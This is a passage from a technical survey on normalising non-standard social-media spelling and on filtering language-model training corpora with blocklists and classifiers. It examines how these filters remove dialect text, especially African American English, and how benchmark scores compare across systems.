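The measure has two weaknesses. It gives a wrong replacement the same score as no replacement when a word needed changing, although a later tool may work better with "ur" than with "your" where the writer meant "you're". It also counts every change that the annotators did not make as damage, even a sensible one. Bucur, Cosma and Dinu (2021), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers*, give the example of "discussing w/ friend". The annotators left "w/" alone, so a system that writes "with" loses a point.

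### Three normalisers compared

The simplest normaliser worth testing is a dictionary, the most-frequent-replacement baseline. It replaces each word with the form annotators most often gave it in the training data, and leaves words absent from that data unchanged. Although it ignores context, it scores 64.9% on English. A few very common changes, such as "u" to "you", make up a large share of the task.

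The best system of 2021 came from ÚFAL, a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague. Samuel and Straka (2021), in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021*, started with ByT5, a language model that reads text as single bytes. Their program marks each word of a sentence in turn, and the model writes a replacement for only the marked word. This is slow, but it is always clear which replacement belongs to which word.

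The team that scored highest on the MultiLexNorm benchmark had little labelled text, so they made more by corrupting Wikipedia at rates taken from the real training data. In English, they changed "people" to "ppl" 39.7% of the time and dropped 46.8% of apostrophes. In Indonesian, which can form a plural by doubling a word, they replaced the repeated word with a "2", as some writers do to save time. Training the model on this text before training it on real examples raised the average error reduction rate from 59.2% to 64.8%. The final version, which combined four models and used more training data, reached 67.3% across the benchmark's 12 datasets, compared with 53.6% for the next best team.

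Ten of those 12 datasets are in Indo-European languages, and all use the Latin alphabet. Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, added Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. They also built a pipeline with three parts:

1. A detector, trained on labelled examples, marks the words that need changing.
2. A dictionary replaces those that annotators nearly always changed in the same way.
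3. A large language model handles the rest. Its prompt contains the marked word in its sentence and eight worked examples.

The detector cuts the text sent to the language model by 95%, which brought the cost of the whole experiment with GPT-4o to about $9.30. It also limits over-normalisation, since the language model cannot alter a word that the detector does not flag. However, later steps cannot recover a word that the detector misses, so even with perfect replacements the pipeline could average no more than 85.6%.

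| Dataset | Baseline | ÚFAL | Pipeline with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.9 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Spanish | 25.6 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| Turkish | 15.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Vietnamese | 75.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 39.2 | 22.5 |
| Thai | 41.9 | 6.9 | 44.0 |
| Korean | 6.4 | −2.4 | −8.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.29 | 53.59 | 53.53 |

*Error reduction rate, in percent; higher is better.*

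The tie between the two systems is misleading for two reasons. First, Buaphet and colleagues retrained ÚFAL's model without the corrupted Wikipedia text, because adapting that step to the new languages was difficult, so its scores are lower than they might be. Second, the tie depends on Thai. Without it, ÚFAL would average 56.5% and the pipeline 54.1%. Each Thai character takes up about three bytes, so a byte-level model like ÚFAL's has to process very long sequences. Converting the Thai text to Latin letters raised ÚFAL's score from 6.9% to 35.4%.

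The dictionary improves the pipeline's results considerably. Without it, GPT-4o's average fell to 49.1%, and its English score fell to 58.6%, which is below the baseline. This is probably because the dictionary records how these annotators normalised text, which a general-purpose model has to infer from eight examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

In Korean, every system except the baseline made the text worse, including the pipeline with each of the three other language models the researchers tried. The text comes from a forum similar to Reddit, and the researchers attribute the low scores partly to emotional nuance, hateful words and missing cultural context. The detector also performed worse on Korean than on any other language.

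Across all the datasets, the pipeline's most common error was choosing the wrong replacement for a word that needed changing. The next most common was over-normalisation, followed by failing to change words that needed it. GPT-4o had the most trouble with misspellings and with foreign words written in the local script. The error reduction rate scores a wrong replacement the same as leaving the word unchanged, so it helps to count wrong replacements separately when choosing a normaliser.

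### Training one model on many languages

Training one normaliser on many languages could help where labelled text is scarce, but it can also make the normaliser less accurate. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained the same small model on between one and 12 of the MultiLexNorm datasets, in 390 runs. Averaged over ten of the datasets, the error reduction rate was 31.2% with one language, 31.6% with two and 19.1% with all 12. The rate for English fell from 38.4% alone to 8.8%. The decline was steeper when Rahbar held the total amount of training text constant, so a lack of data does not explain it. The cause seems to be that the languages have to share the model's limited capacity.

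Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of that average because the model always scored below zero on them. Their scores rose as languages were added, unlike those of the other languages, but never enough to be useful. Their training sets contain only about 550 and 920 changed words, probably too few to learn from.

These results apply to very small models. Rahbar's has 1.5 million parameters, while ÚFAL's has 300 million, and even Rahbar's best English score is far below that of the dictionary baseline. Rahbar's model also processes each word without the rest of its sentence. A larger model could probably handle more languages before its scores dropped, but there is some evidence of the same problem at a larger scale. Bucur and colleagues adapted mBART, a translation model that already covered 50 languages. Separate models for each language averaged 6.7%, while a single model for all of them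 averaged −32.9%, largely because it only repeated the first word of each sentence in Croatian and Slovenian. Samuel and Straka trained a separate model for each dataset in ÚFAL's winning system, although Rahbar describes it as one model for all languages.

### Choices that come before the model

A normaliser learns what its annotators considered normal, and annotators disagree about that. Under the rules of a 2015 competition, *Lexical Normalisation for English Tweets*, annotators had to expand "lol" to "laughing out loud", use American spelling, and leave a word unchanged when they were unsure. They changed "i aint messin with no1s wifey yo lol" to "i ain't messing with no one's wifey you laughing out loud", keeping "wifey" but replacing "yo", which was probably an exclamation, with "you".

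Other datasets leave "lol" unchanged, since few people would write it out. In MultiLexNorm, "i coulda swore lol nvm" becomes "i could have swore lol never mind". The older dataset that Eisenstein criticised left "imma" and "hella" unchanged. A system that changed "imma" to "I'm going to" would lose points on that dataset, even if the change helped a parser. Because words like "lol" are so frequent, a dataset's rule for handling them can noticeably change a system's score.

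When annotators disagree, it is mostly about whether to change a word, rather than what to replace it with. In one dataset that van der Goot examined, annotators who agreed that a word needed changing chose the same replacement 98.7% of the time. Agreement on which words to change is usually measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 in one dataset but only 0.59 in the 2015 English data, from which MultiLexNorm takes its English tweets. ÚFAL's full 2021 system scored 75.6% on those tweets, and some of the remaining quarter may reflect debatable annotations rather than model errors.

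Nishimwe and colleagues found that rules for translating social media posts differ just as much across the four datasets they examined. Under the "transfer" rule, for example, "lol" becomes "mdr" in French.

| Feature | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise |
| Stretched words | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
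| "Gonna", "u" | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |
| "LOL", "TBH" | Normalise if natural | Normalise if natural | Transfer | Transfer |
| Swear words | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Swear words with asterisks | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |

None of the four tones down profanity. Normalising a swear word with asterisks means restoring the missing letters. The annotators who rewrote AAE in standard English for *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) were likewise told to keep profanity and uncensor it. These guidelines treat the asterisk as the departure from the standard and the swear word as part of the meaning. A builder who normalises this way and then applies a blocklist will remove more text, because the list will match words that writers had disguised.

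All four sets of rules correct grammar, and dialect grammar is easily mistaken for an error. Bawden and Sagot marked dialect forms in 22 sentences of the original RoCS-MT, a set of Reddit posts that they normalised by hand. When they revised the set, they found that they had sometimes corrected too much, and they reversed some corrections to preserve grammatical differences between dialects (Bawden and Sagot, 2025, *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*).

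Normalisers that work word by word avoid part of this problem. Their datasets do not insert, delete or reorder words, except to split or join them, so "he at home" does not become "he is at home". But they do replace dialect vocabulary. The 2015 English data changes "fina", a spelling of "finna", to "going to". It also changes "gon" to "gonna", so it keeps one informal future form and replaces another that is associated with AAE. In Slovene, CJVT's *Introduction to Normalization* has annotators change the dialect form "nauta" (you two will not) to the standard "ne bosta". This makes sense for a parser trained on standard Slovene, but it removes the forms a dialectologist would want to study.

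### Whether later tasks improve

The best evidence that a normaliser helps is an improvement in the task that follows it. In an early test, *To Normalize, or Not to Normalize* (van der Goot, Plank and Nissim, 2017) compared two ways to improve a part-of-speech tagger trained on 1,576 tweets. The first was to normalise new tweets before tagging them. The second, a form of domain adaptation, was to start the tagger with word embeddings learned from 760 million unnormalised tweets.

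| Method | All words | Standard words | Non-standard words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets as written | 82.2 | 86.1 | 50.8 |
| Normalised | 84.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 |
| Embeddings from tweets | 88.5 | 91.2 | 71.1 |
| Both | 88.9 | 90.1 | 78.5 |

*Tagging accuracy on development data, in percent.*

Normalising greatly improved accuracy on non-standard words, but these were only about 12% of the total. It slightly reduced accuracy on standard words, both with and without the embeddings. Even with normalisation by hand, accuracy reached only 86.7%, lower than with the embeddings and no normalisation. Adding normalisation to the embeddings made a statistically significant difference on only one of two further test sets. The tagger is long obsolete, but measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of words is still useful, because the overall figure can hide a loss on one kind, as it did here.

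The 2021 MultiLexNorm competition tested how normalisation affects parsing. The organisers trained parsers on text from outside social media, then ran them on seven collections of social media text before and after normalisation.

| Test text | As written | Baseline | ÚFAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 59.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| English tweets, first set | 53.6 | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| English tweets, second set | 60.0 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
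| German tweets | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Italian tweets, first set | 66.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Italian tweets, second set | 70.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Turkish tweets | 55.0 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |

*Share of words attached to the right word with the right grammatical label, in percent.*

Normalising helped on average, but ÚFAL's system made parsing slightly worse on the second English set and on Turkish. Its error reduction rate was 67.3%, compared with 38.4% for the baseline, but it improved parsing by only 0.9 points more. The gain of 3.5 points on AAE tweets was one of the largest, which suggests that normalising does not always make tools work worse for dialect writers. Since the normaliser could not supply missing words, this gain presumably came from changes to spelling and vocabulary. It also depended on a parser that had not been trained on social media text.

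Other tests from that period found small gains. Van der Goot and Çetinoğlu used normalisation to improve tagging of mixed Turkish and German text by a relative 5.4%. Bucur and colleagues' normaliser scored less than half as well as the baseline at normalising English, but it still helped with two English tasks. A combined measure of accuracy rose from 22.7% to 23.4% for recognising emotions in tweets about museums, and from 57.2% to 58.1% for detecting offensive language. Normalising helped because the classifier simply weighted individual words, and it left fewer spellings to learn. It has less room to improve a large language model that can already interpret most of these spellings.

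More recent evidence comes from translation. Bawden and Sagot gave 56 systems, most of them large language models, the Reddit posts from RoCS-MT both as written and normalised by hand. Translations of the normalised posts generally scored better, with especially large differences for Icelandic and Maasai on one of the two automatic measures. This suggests that normalising may still help with languages that have little training data. But standard language may also score higher on these measures regardless of translation quality. One test sentence begins "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte". One system left it in English instead of translating it into Czech, and scored 52.8 on the first measure. GPT-4.1 translated it, stretching the Czech words to match, and scored 49.6. GPT-4.1 did score higher than that system on the second measure. To find out whether normalising improved a translation,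 a builder needs people who can read both languages.

### How over-normalisation shows itself

Over-normalisation is easiest to notice when a system rewrites whole sentences. Bucur and colleagues' system translated the English words in *Why Germany says "nein"* into German, although the phrase needed no changes. Word-by-word systems make less obvious mistakes, which may only appear in the results of a later task.

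Van der Goot warns that normalising can harm sentiment analysis, for example by putting words typed in capitals into lower case. Changing "soooo" to "so" removes a similar clue to intensity. If losing these clues affects the results, strongly positive or negative messages should drift towards neutral. A builder can check by comparing the system's labels for the same messages before and after normalisation, looking separately at messages that contained capitals or stretched words. If labels move away from neutral as often as towards it, the cause is probably something else. People should also label a sample of the original messages, because a changed label might be a corrected one.

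Over-normalisation can erase the dialect forms that a researcher wants to study. Suppose a researcher wants to map where people write "finna" and uses a normaliser trained on the 2015 English data. The normaliser changes every "finna" it recognises to "going to", which people write everywhere, so the regional pattern disappears. The error reduction rate doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts each of these changes as a success. Counting known dialect forms before and after normalisation would reveal it.

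The researcher can still recover the pattern if the builder has kept the original text and a record of the changes. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources, recommends storing the raw spelling, the normalised spelling, the rule that connects them and whether the change can be undone. In its example, the Gulf Arabic "chinna" becomes "kinna" in a conventional spelling. Because the rule merges "ch" with "k", a reader who sees only "kinna" can't tell how the writer spelled or pronounced it.

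## Removing text that contains listed words

Blocklists are the crudest kind of corpus filter. The best-documented one is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which was used to build C4 and includes "porn", "sex", a homophobic slur and the n-word with a final -a. Shutterstock, a stock image company, created the list to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. The company concedes that the choice of words is subjective, and its test was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test makes sense for a search box, where leaving out "sex" removes one suggestion, but a corpus filter can remove a whole page because it contains that word.

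*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how C4 was made from Common Crawl's pages for April 2019. The cleaning rules removed any page that contained a listed word, a curly bracket (which usually indicates computer code) or fewer than five sentences. The paper's stated reason was that offensive language, code and placeholder text were unlikely to help with the tasks being studied, such as translation and summarisation.

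A blocklist is well suited to hundreds of millions of pages because looking up words takes little computing power and no labelled examples. Anyone can also read the list and see why a page was removed, which is seldom possible with a classifier. Even *Negative words can be harmful*, a blog post that urges people to stop using this list, grants that word lists are convenient for very large corpora. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), every page with a listed word was also removed from mC4, a multilingual version of C4.

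### What the list removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made by the same rules but without the blocklist. Deas and colleagues later counted the African American English documents in both versions.

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| All words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |
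| Documents classed as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| AAE share of documents | 0.113% | 0.077% | 32% |

Filtering with the list removed a much larger share of the words than of the documents because the removed documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 words compared with about 430 for the rest. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, even if the rest of it is mild.

To find out what the removed pages were about, Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The share of pages that the list removed by mistake is therefore below 69%, but the grouping does not show how far below.

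The researchers also checked whether pages that mention particular identities were more likely to disappear. For each of 22 search patterns, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{removed} \mid \text{page contains the term})}{p(\text{removed})}$$

A value above zero means that the filter removed pages with the term more often than average. The highest values were for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". The researchers read samples of 50 documents. Most were the kind that the filter was meant to catch, but 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating, and "same-sex" contains a listed word.

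A similar pattern appears in newer web text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among them, the Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

The differences between dialects were larger still. Dodge and colleagues ran the dialect-alignment model on every document and assigned each to the group with the highest score. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as AAE and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned ones and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were White-aligned, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% AAE.

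The counts by Deas and colleagues broadly confirm this. The blocklist cut AAE's share of the corpus by about a third, from about one document in 880 to one in 1,300. But AAE was already so rare that a corpus built without the blocklist would still contain hardly any.

### How far to trust the dialect figures

The two studies used the same dialect-alignment model but found different removal rates for AAE, 42% and 37%. A likely reason is that Deas and colleagues used a broader definition, which included documents that scored above 0.3 for AAE even when another group scored higher. These mixed documents may contain fewer listed words, which would lower the removal rate.

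The model's weakness on web pages is a more serious problem for both figures. Native speakers found AAE features in fewer than half of the texts they judged, even though they saw only documents that scored 0.5 or more. But 79% of the documents left in C4 that the model counted as AAE scored below 0.5. A score barely above 0.25 can be enough, because the model divides the score among four groups. The safest conclusion is that the list removes pages that share vocabulary with tweets from Black neighbourhoods about five to seven times as often as it removes other pages.

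Rap lyrics may contribute to the difference, since they often contain listed words and the model tends to class them as AAE, but they seem to have raised the overall removal rate for AAE documents only slightly. Deas and colleagues searched these documents for sequences of eight word pieces that also occurred in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Nearly 15% of the documents contained such a sequence before filtering, and 12% did after. These figures imply that filtering removed about half of the documents with lyrics and about 35% of the others. The effect could be larger, because the collection doesn't include every song.

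There is also some evidence that the filter removed real dialect. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect 17 grammatical constructions associated with AAE, and all of them became less frequent after filtering. The most common construction before filtering, leaving out "is" as in "he running", was much less prominent afterwards. This program was not designed for web pages either, but it detects grammatical constructions, so a list of rappers' names is less likely to cause a false detection.

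Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on the filtered corpus will work poorly on text by and about the affected groups. This is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it. They do describe one direct effect on T5, the model C4 was built to train. T5's makers derived its vocabulary from the filtered text, so T5 has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

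### Harmless words and disguised ones

Blocklists delete harmless text because they match words regardless of meaning. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied the Shutterstock list to web pages from 2024, and the five most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and "sex" appears in articles on sex education. Many other words have harmless senses too. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful words, collected 2,503 candidates that each had at least one derogatory and one neutral sense in Wiktionary.

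A blocklist also misses offensive text that contains no listed word, such as an insult made by innuendo, and text in which the writer has disguised a listed word. Deas and colleagues asked their three native speakers to judge whether a language model should generate each AAE text and whether the text reinforced stereotypes. The speakers judged 28.9% of the AAE texts that remained in C4 inappropriate to generate and 24.5% stereotype-reinforcing. Many of these contained swear words that were respelled or censored with asterisks. One reads "He gon fuk around & drown off this?", and another is a fan's message about rap music with most of the swear word replaced by asterisks.

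Neither message attacks anyone, so catching more disguised spellings, for instance by normalising the text first, would not necessarily make the filter better at finding harm and would probably remove even more AAE.

The percentages are uncertain because the judges rarely agreed. Kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02, about chance level, for stereotypes, so the stereotype percentage depends heavily on who judged each text. Both kappa values are based on only about 14 texts per pair of judges. The researchers avoided detailed definitions because they wanted each judge's own view.

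The same ratings provide the best defence of the blocklist. The judges found higher rates of inappropriate and stereotype-reinforcing text in the version of C4 without it, so the list removed some of what its makers wanted to exclude. A builder might reasonably accept losing 8% of documents for that, particularly from so large a corpus. But the ratings compare the list only with no filter, so they do not show that deleting whole pages is necessary, and the list removes far more than 8% of documents in AAE. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

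### Repairing a blocklist

A builder who still wants a blocklist can make it less destructive, most easily by requiring more than one match. *WebCode2M* (2024), a dataset for turning web page designs into code, uses a threshold because ordinary pages may contain a few listed words while adult sites contain many. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model for phones, uses the English and German versions of the Shutterstock list but removes a text only when the proportion of profane words is too high.

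Filtering by the proportion of listed words protects long pages that contain only a few. One "sex" in a 1,400-word medical article is 0.07% of the text. But a single swear word in a ten-word post is 10%, so the rule could still remove many short, casual messages, where people often write in dialect. A fixed count works against long texts instead, because a long novel may contain as many listed words as a short pornographic story.

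#### Changing the list

A filter can also treat different kinds of listed words differently. *Negative words can be harmful* introduces ToxicTrig, a software package that divides listed words into three categories: harmless identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", identity terms that may be offensive, including reclaimed slurs, and ordinary profanity. A builder could ignore the first category, check the context of the second and set a high threshold for the third. The filter would then no longer delete a page just for containing "queer". But ToxicTrig only identifies the words, so the builder still needs a rule or a person to judge how the writer used them. Even if the builder dropped identity terms from the list, the filter would still delete a page about same-sex marriage if "sex" stayed on the list.

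Checking how many documents each word removes can also reveal faulty matches. *UniMax* (2023) dropped any term from the mC4 lists that had removed more than 10% of the documents in a language. These terms were all in Chinese or Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, so the filter had matched them inside common, harmless words. Dropping them more than doubled the size of the Chinese corpus.

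The UniMax team also let through a random 0.1% of pages with listed words, so that a model would see every word at least occasionally. They expected this to help with tasks such as detecting toxicity. It would do little to keep dialect in the data, because it would restore only about 166 of the 166,428 AAE documents that the C4 blocklist removed.

#### Removing less than a page

The builder can also delete only the sentence with the listed word. This keeps most of a long page, though the remaining sentences may no longer make sense together. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) point out in *IF-GUIDE* that a training document can be thousands of word pieces long and mostly harmless even if part of it is toxic. In one experiment, they estimated which documents contributed most to a small model's toxic output, removed them and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity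 by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They selected the documents statistically, without a blocklist, but the result shows how much useful text whole-document removal can discard.

A more precise method filters individual words or word pieces. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes two versions. In the first, the model reads the unwanted words as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces those words, so the model never sees them. Either version would let a developer keep a conversation in AAE without training the model to predict a slur in it. The experiments were on medical text, so it is unclear how well the method would work for offensive language.

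Some corpus builders filter by web address instead of matching words in the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports blocking adult sites with a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. RefinedWeb's makers chose this method partly because the C4 blocklist had removed too much legal and medical text. Deas and colleagues classed 0.12% of RefinedWeb's documents as AAE, about the same as in C4 without the blocklist. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the filter explains the figure. Filtering by address also leaves offensive posts from ordinary websites in the corpus.

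#### Publishing what the filter removes

Whatever the rule, builders can measure whom it affects and publish the results. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this for sentences that mentioned real people, whom they matched to public records of gender and origin. The Shutterstock list removed these shares of the mentions:

| Group mentioned | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Western women | 4.2% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% |
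| Western men | 2.3% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% |

These figures cover the people mentioned in the text, not who wrote it or in what dialect. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers in the study, the occupation that filtering removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from material that the filters were meant to remove. Estimating how much requires reading a sample of the removed text.

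Few outsiders can check what a filter removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to reproduce their filtering. Dodge and colleagues could examine the C4 blocklist because its makers had published their scripts, although running them cost thousands of dollars. They then released the unfiltered versions for download, which let Deas and colleagues check the effect on AAE four years later.

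## Filtering a corpus with language, quality and toxicity classifiers

Unlike a blocklist, a classifier scores a whole text, so it may be able to tell a medical article from pornography. Modern corpus builders usually run several classifiers in sequence, one to identify the language, one to score quality and often a third to score toxicity. How each classifier scores dialect depends largely on the examples it was trained on.

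Simple rules and the removal of duplicates eliminate most web text before it reaches a classifier. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, rules on features such as length and repetition remove 76% of the documents, and the language classifier removes another 2.5%. *From Data to Device* reports that rules and the removal of duplicates cut the text for the German-first model ELMOD from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion. One of ELMOD's rules requires a minimum share of very common German words, such as "und" and "nicht", from a standard list. Text by a Swiss German writer who spells "nicht" as "nöd" would contain fewer of these words, but nobody has measured how much dialect the rule removes.

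### Language identification

Many corpus builders identify languages with fastText, a classifier that works mainly from words and short runs of letters. Its standard language identifier was trained on Wikipedia, a collection of example sentences and a news site. Spellings such as "iont" and "talmbout" are rare in those sources, so they provide little evidence that a text is English. A long article has plenty of other words that identify it as English, but a short message may not. Blodgett and O'Connor found in 2017 that language identifiers recognise tweets in African American English (AAE) as English less reliably than other tweets.

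In 2024, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues found a geographical version of the same problem, in which language identifiers missed some English text from particular parts of the world. For *AboutMe*, they collected 10.3 million website creators' descriptions of themselves, extracted the creators' interests, social roles and locations, and ran ten language and quality filters on their pages.

Builders can reduce these losses by changing how they use the score. Olmo 3 requires an English score of at least 0.65, so it drops a page that scores 0.6 even if every other language scores far lower. ELMOD uses only the label, so it keeps a page if German is the most likely language, whatever the score.

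In a multilingual corpus, a page's language label also determines which filters apply to it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a Swiss open model trained on 1,811 languages, with quality filters applied in the 20 languages with the most text and toxicity filters in nine. A page in a regional variety has to pass the German filters if the identifier labels it as German, but it enters the corpus without either check if the variety has its own label and little text online.

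### Quality filters

The quality filter for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, became a model for many later filters. OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. It then removed documents that were too unlike these sources, as Stranisci and Hardmeier explain. The filter therefore treated text as high quality if it resembled text that editors had corrected or Reddit users had recommended, neither of which contains much dialect.

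In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues ran a quality filter of the type used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass as high quality. Because all the articles were student journalism, the contrast between news and casual chat cannot explain this difference. The filter's scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Lucy and colleagues later found that some quality classifiers in effect selected pages by topic.

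Another kind of quality filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

*n* is the number of words, and *p(wᵢ)* is the probability the model gives word *i*, usually based on the words before it. If a model trained on Wikipedia gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If respelling two of the words lowers their probabilities to 1 in a million each, the perplexity rises to about 630, although the meaning has not changed.

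Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) use a related score in *The Common Pile v0.1* to remove badly scanned documents from a corpus of openly licensed text. Their model scores text only by how common each word is, so a page of phonetic spellings could score much like a page of scanning errors. They remove only documents with extremely low scores, which should spare a text with a few unusual spellings.

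#### From resemblance to educational value

Many developers now filter for educational value instead of resemblance to Wikipedia. The classifier used to select FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb was trained on ratings by the language model Llama 3. ELMOD's builders used the same approach. They had a language model rate 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings so that they could score the whole corpus with less computation. More than half of the corpus scored between 0 and 1, and they kept documents that scored at least 2.

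A filter for educational value can remove nearly all dialect without responding to dialect features. People write dialect mostly in conversation, and a conversation between friends has little educational value in any variety of English, while textbooks are mostly in the standard language. ELMOD's builders note that the texts they excluded, such as advertisements, index pages and logs of social media activity, were not necessarily harmful.

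They chose the threshold by training small models on text filtered at different minimum scores and testing them on German versions of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. A minimum score of 2 gave better results than 1, and raising it to 3 did not improve them further. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold for those tasks, but if the tests contain no dialect, they cannot measure what a model loses when the filter removes it.

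A language model rewrote documents that scored just below the threshold, between 1.5 and 2, in the style of a specialist textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. This normalisation reduced the text from 84 billion to 73 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the builders think it probably dropped colloquial material. The originals scored too low to keep, so a model trained on the corpus learns only from the rewritten versions of these documents.

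Quality scores can also determine how often a model is trained on a document. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which takes most of its web text from collections that Nvidia had already sorted into quality tiers. Its builders left out the medium tier and repeated the higher ones. From one German web collection, they kept only the tenth with the highest educational scores and used it 8.4 times in the first phase of training, so a small difference in score could determine whether a page was repeated or excluded.

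### Toxicity classifiers and the threshold

Apertus is a useful example of toxicity filtering because its builders published the procedure and the trained classifiers. They worked as follows:

1. They took texts that the AI company PleIAs had released with toxicity labels. These cover bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, as well as violence and abuse. A text with a score above zero on any of the five counted as toxic. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexual toxicity.
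2. Toxic examples were scarce, so they discarded harmless ones until each language had equal numbers of both. They set aside 10% of the examples to check the classifier.
3. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, converted each text into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the whole document.
4. A small neural network for each language learned to tell toxic embeddings from harmless ones.
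5. The network scored the web documents in its language, and the builders removed the 5% with the highest scores.

Removing a fixed percentage of documents makes the amount of lost text predictable but ignores how much toxic text a language has. If the filter removes 5% of the Dutch documents and only 1% are toxic, four-fifths of the removed documents will be harmless, even if the classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one. If 10% are toxic, half of the toxic documents will remain. A fixed score threshold would let the amount removed vary, but the builders would have to choose a suitable threshold for each language. The classifiers learned from data that was half toxic, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a typical web page has a 50% chance of being toxic.

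Dialect can get a high toxicity score because a classifier learns the features its toxic examples share. If swear words and slurs appear mostly in texts that people labelled toxic, the classifier will give a higher score to a friendly message containing profanity or a reclaimed slur. Apertus's low threshold for toxic examples may add to this, since a text with a mild score for one kind of bias counts the same as a violent threat.

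Dolma, a corpus built for an earlier Olmo model, uses two fastText classifiers, which Kandpal and colleagues reused for the Common Pile. Both were trained on a public set of online comments, labelled for toxicity, from a competition organised by Jigsaw, a Google unit. They need less computing power than Apertus's classifiers, but fastText makes little use of word order, so it has less information about how a writer is using a swear word. Dolma's builders checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception to usual practice.

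A corpus builder can also keep toxic text in a separate subset. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) does this with documents in its Portuguese corpus that have a toxicity score above 3. It excludes these 2.9 million documents, less than 1% of the total, from pretraining but publishes them for research on toxicity. Every document in the corpus comes with its quality and toxicity scores, so other builders can choose a different threshold or check which dialects the original one affected.

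| Model or corpus | Quality filter | Filter for toxicity or profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Keeps the top 33%, later 10%, of web text in 20 languages | Removes the most toxic 5% in each of nine languages |
| Common Pile (2025) | Removes only the noisiest web text | Removes text that Dolma's two classifiers flag |
| Tucano 2 (2026) | Uses classifiers and scores every document | Moves documents that score above 3 to a separate subset |
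| ELMOD (2026) | Keeps documents that score at least 2 out of 5 for educational value | Removes documents with more than 0.5% listed words |
| Soofi S (2026) | Keeps the higher tiers, and the top 10% of some German web text | None of its own described in the data section |

### Whether a quality filter also removes toxic text

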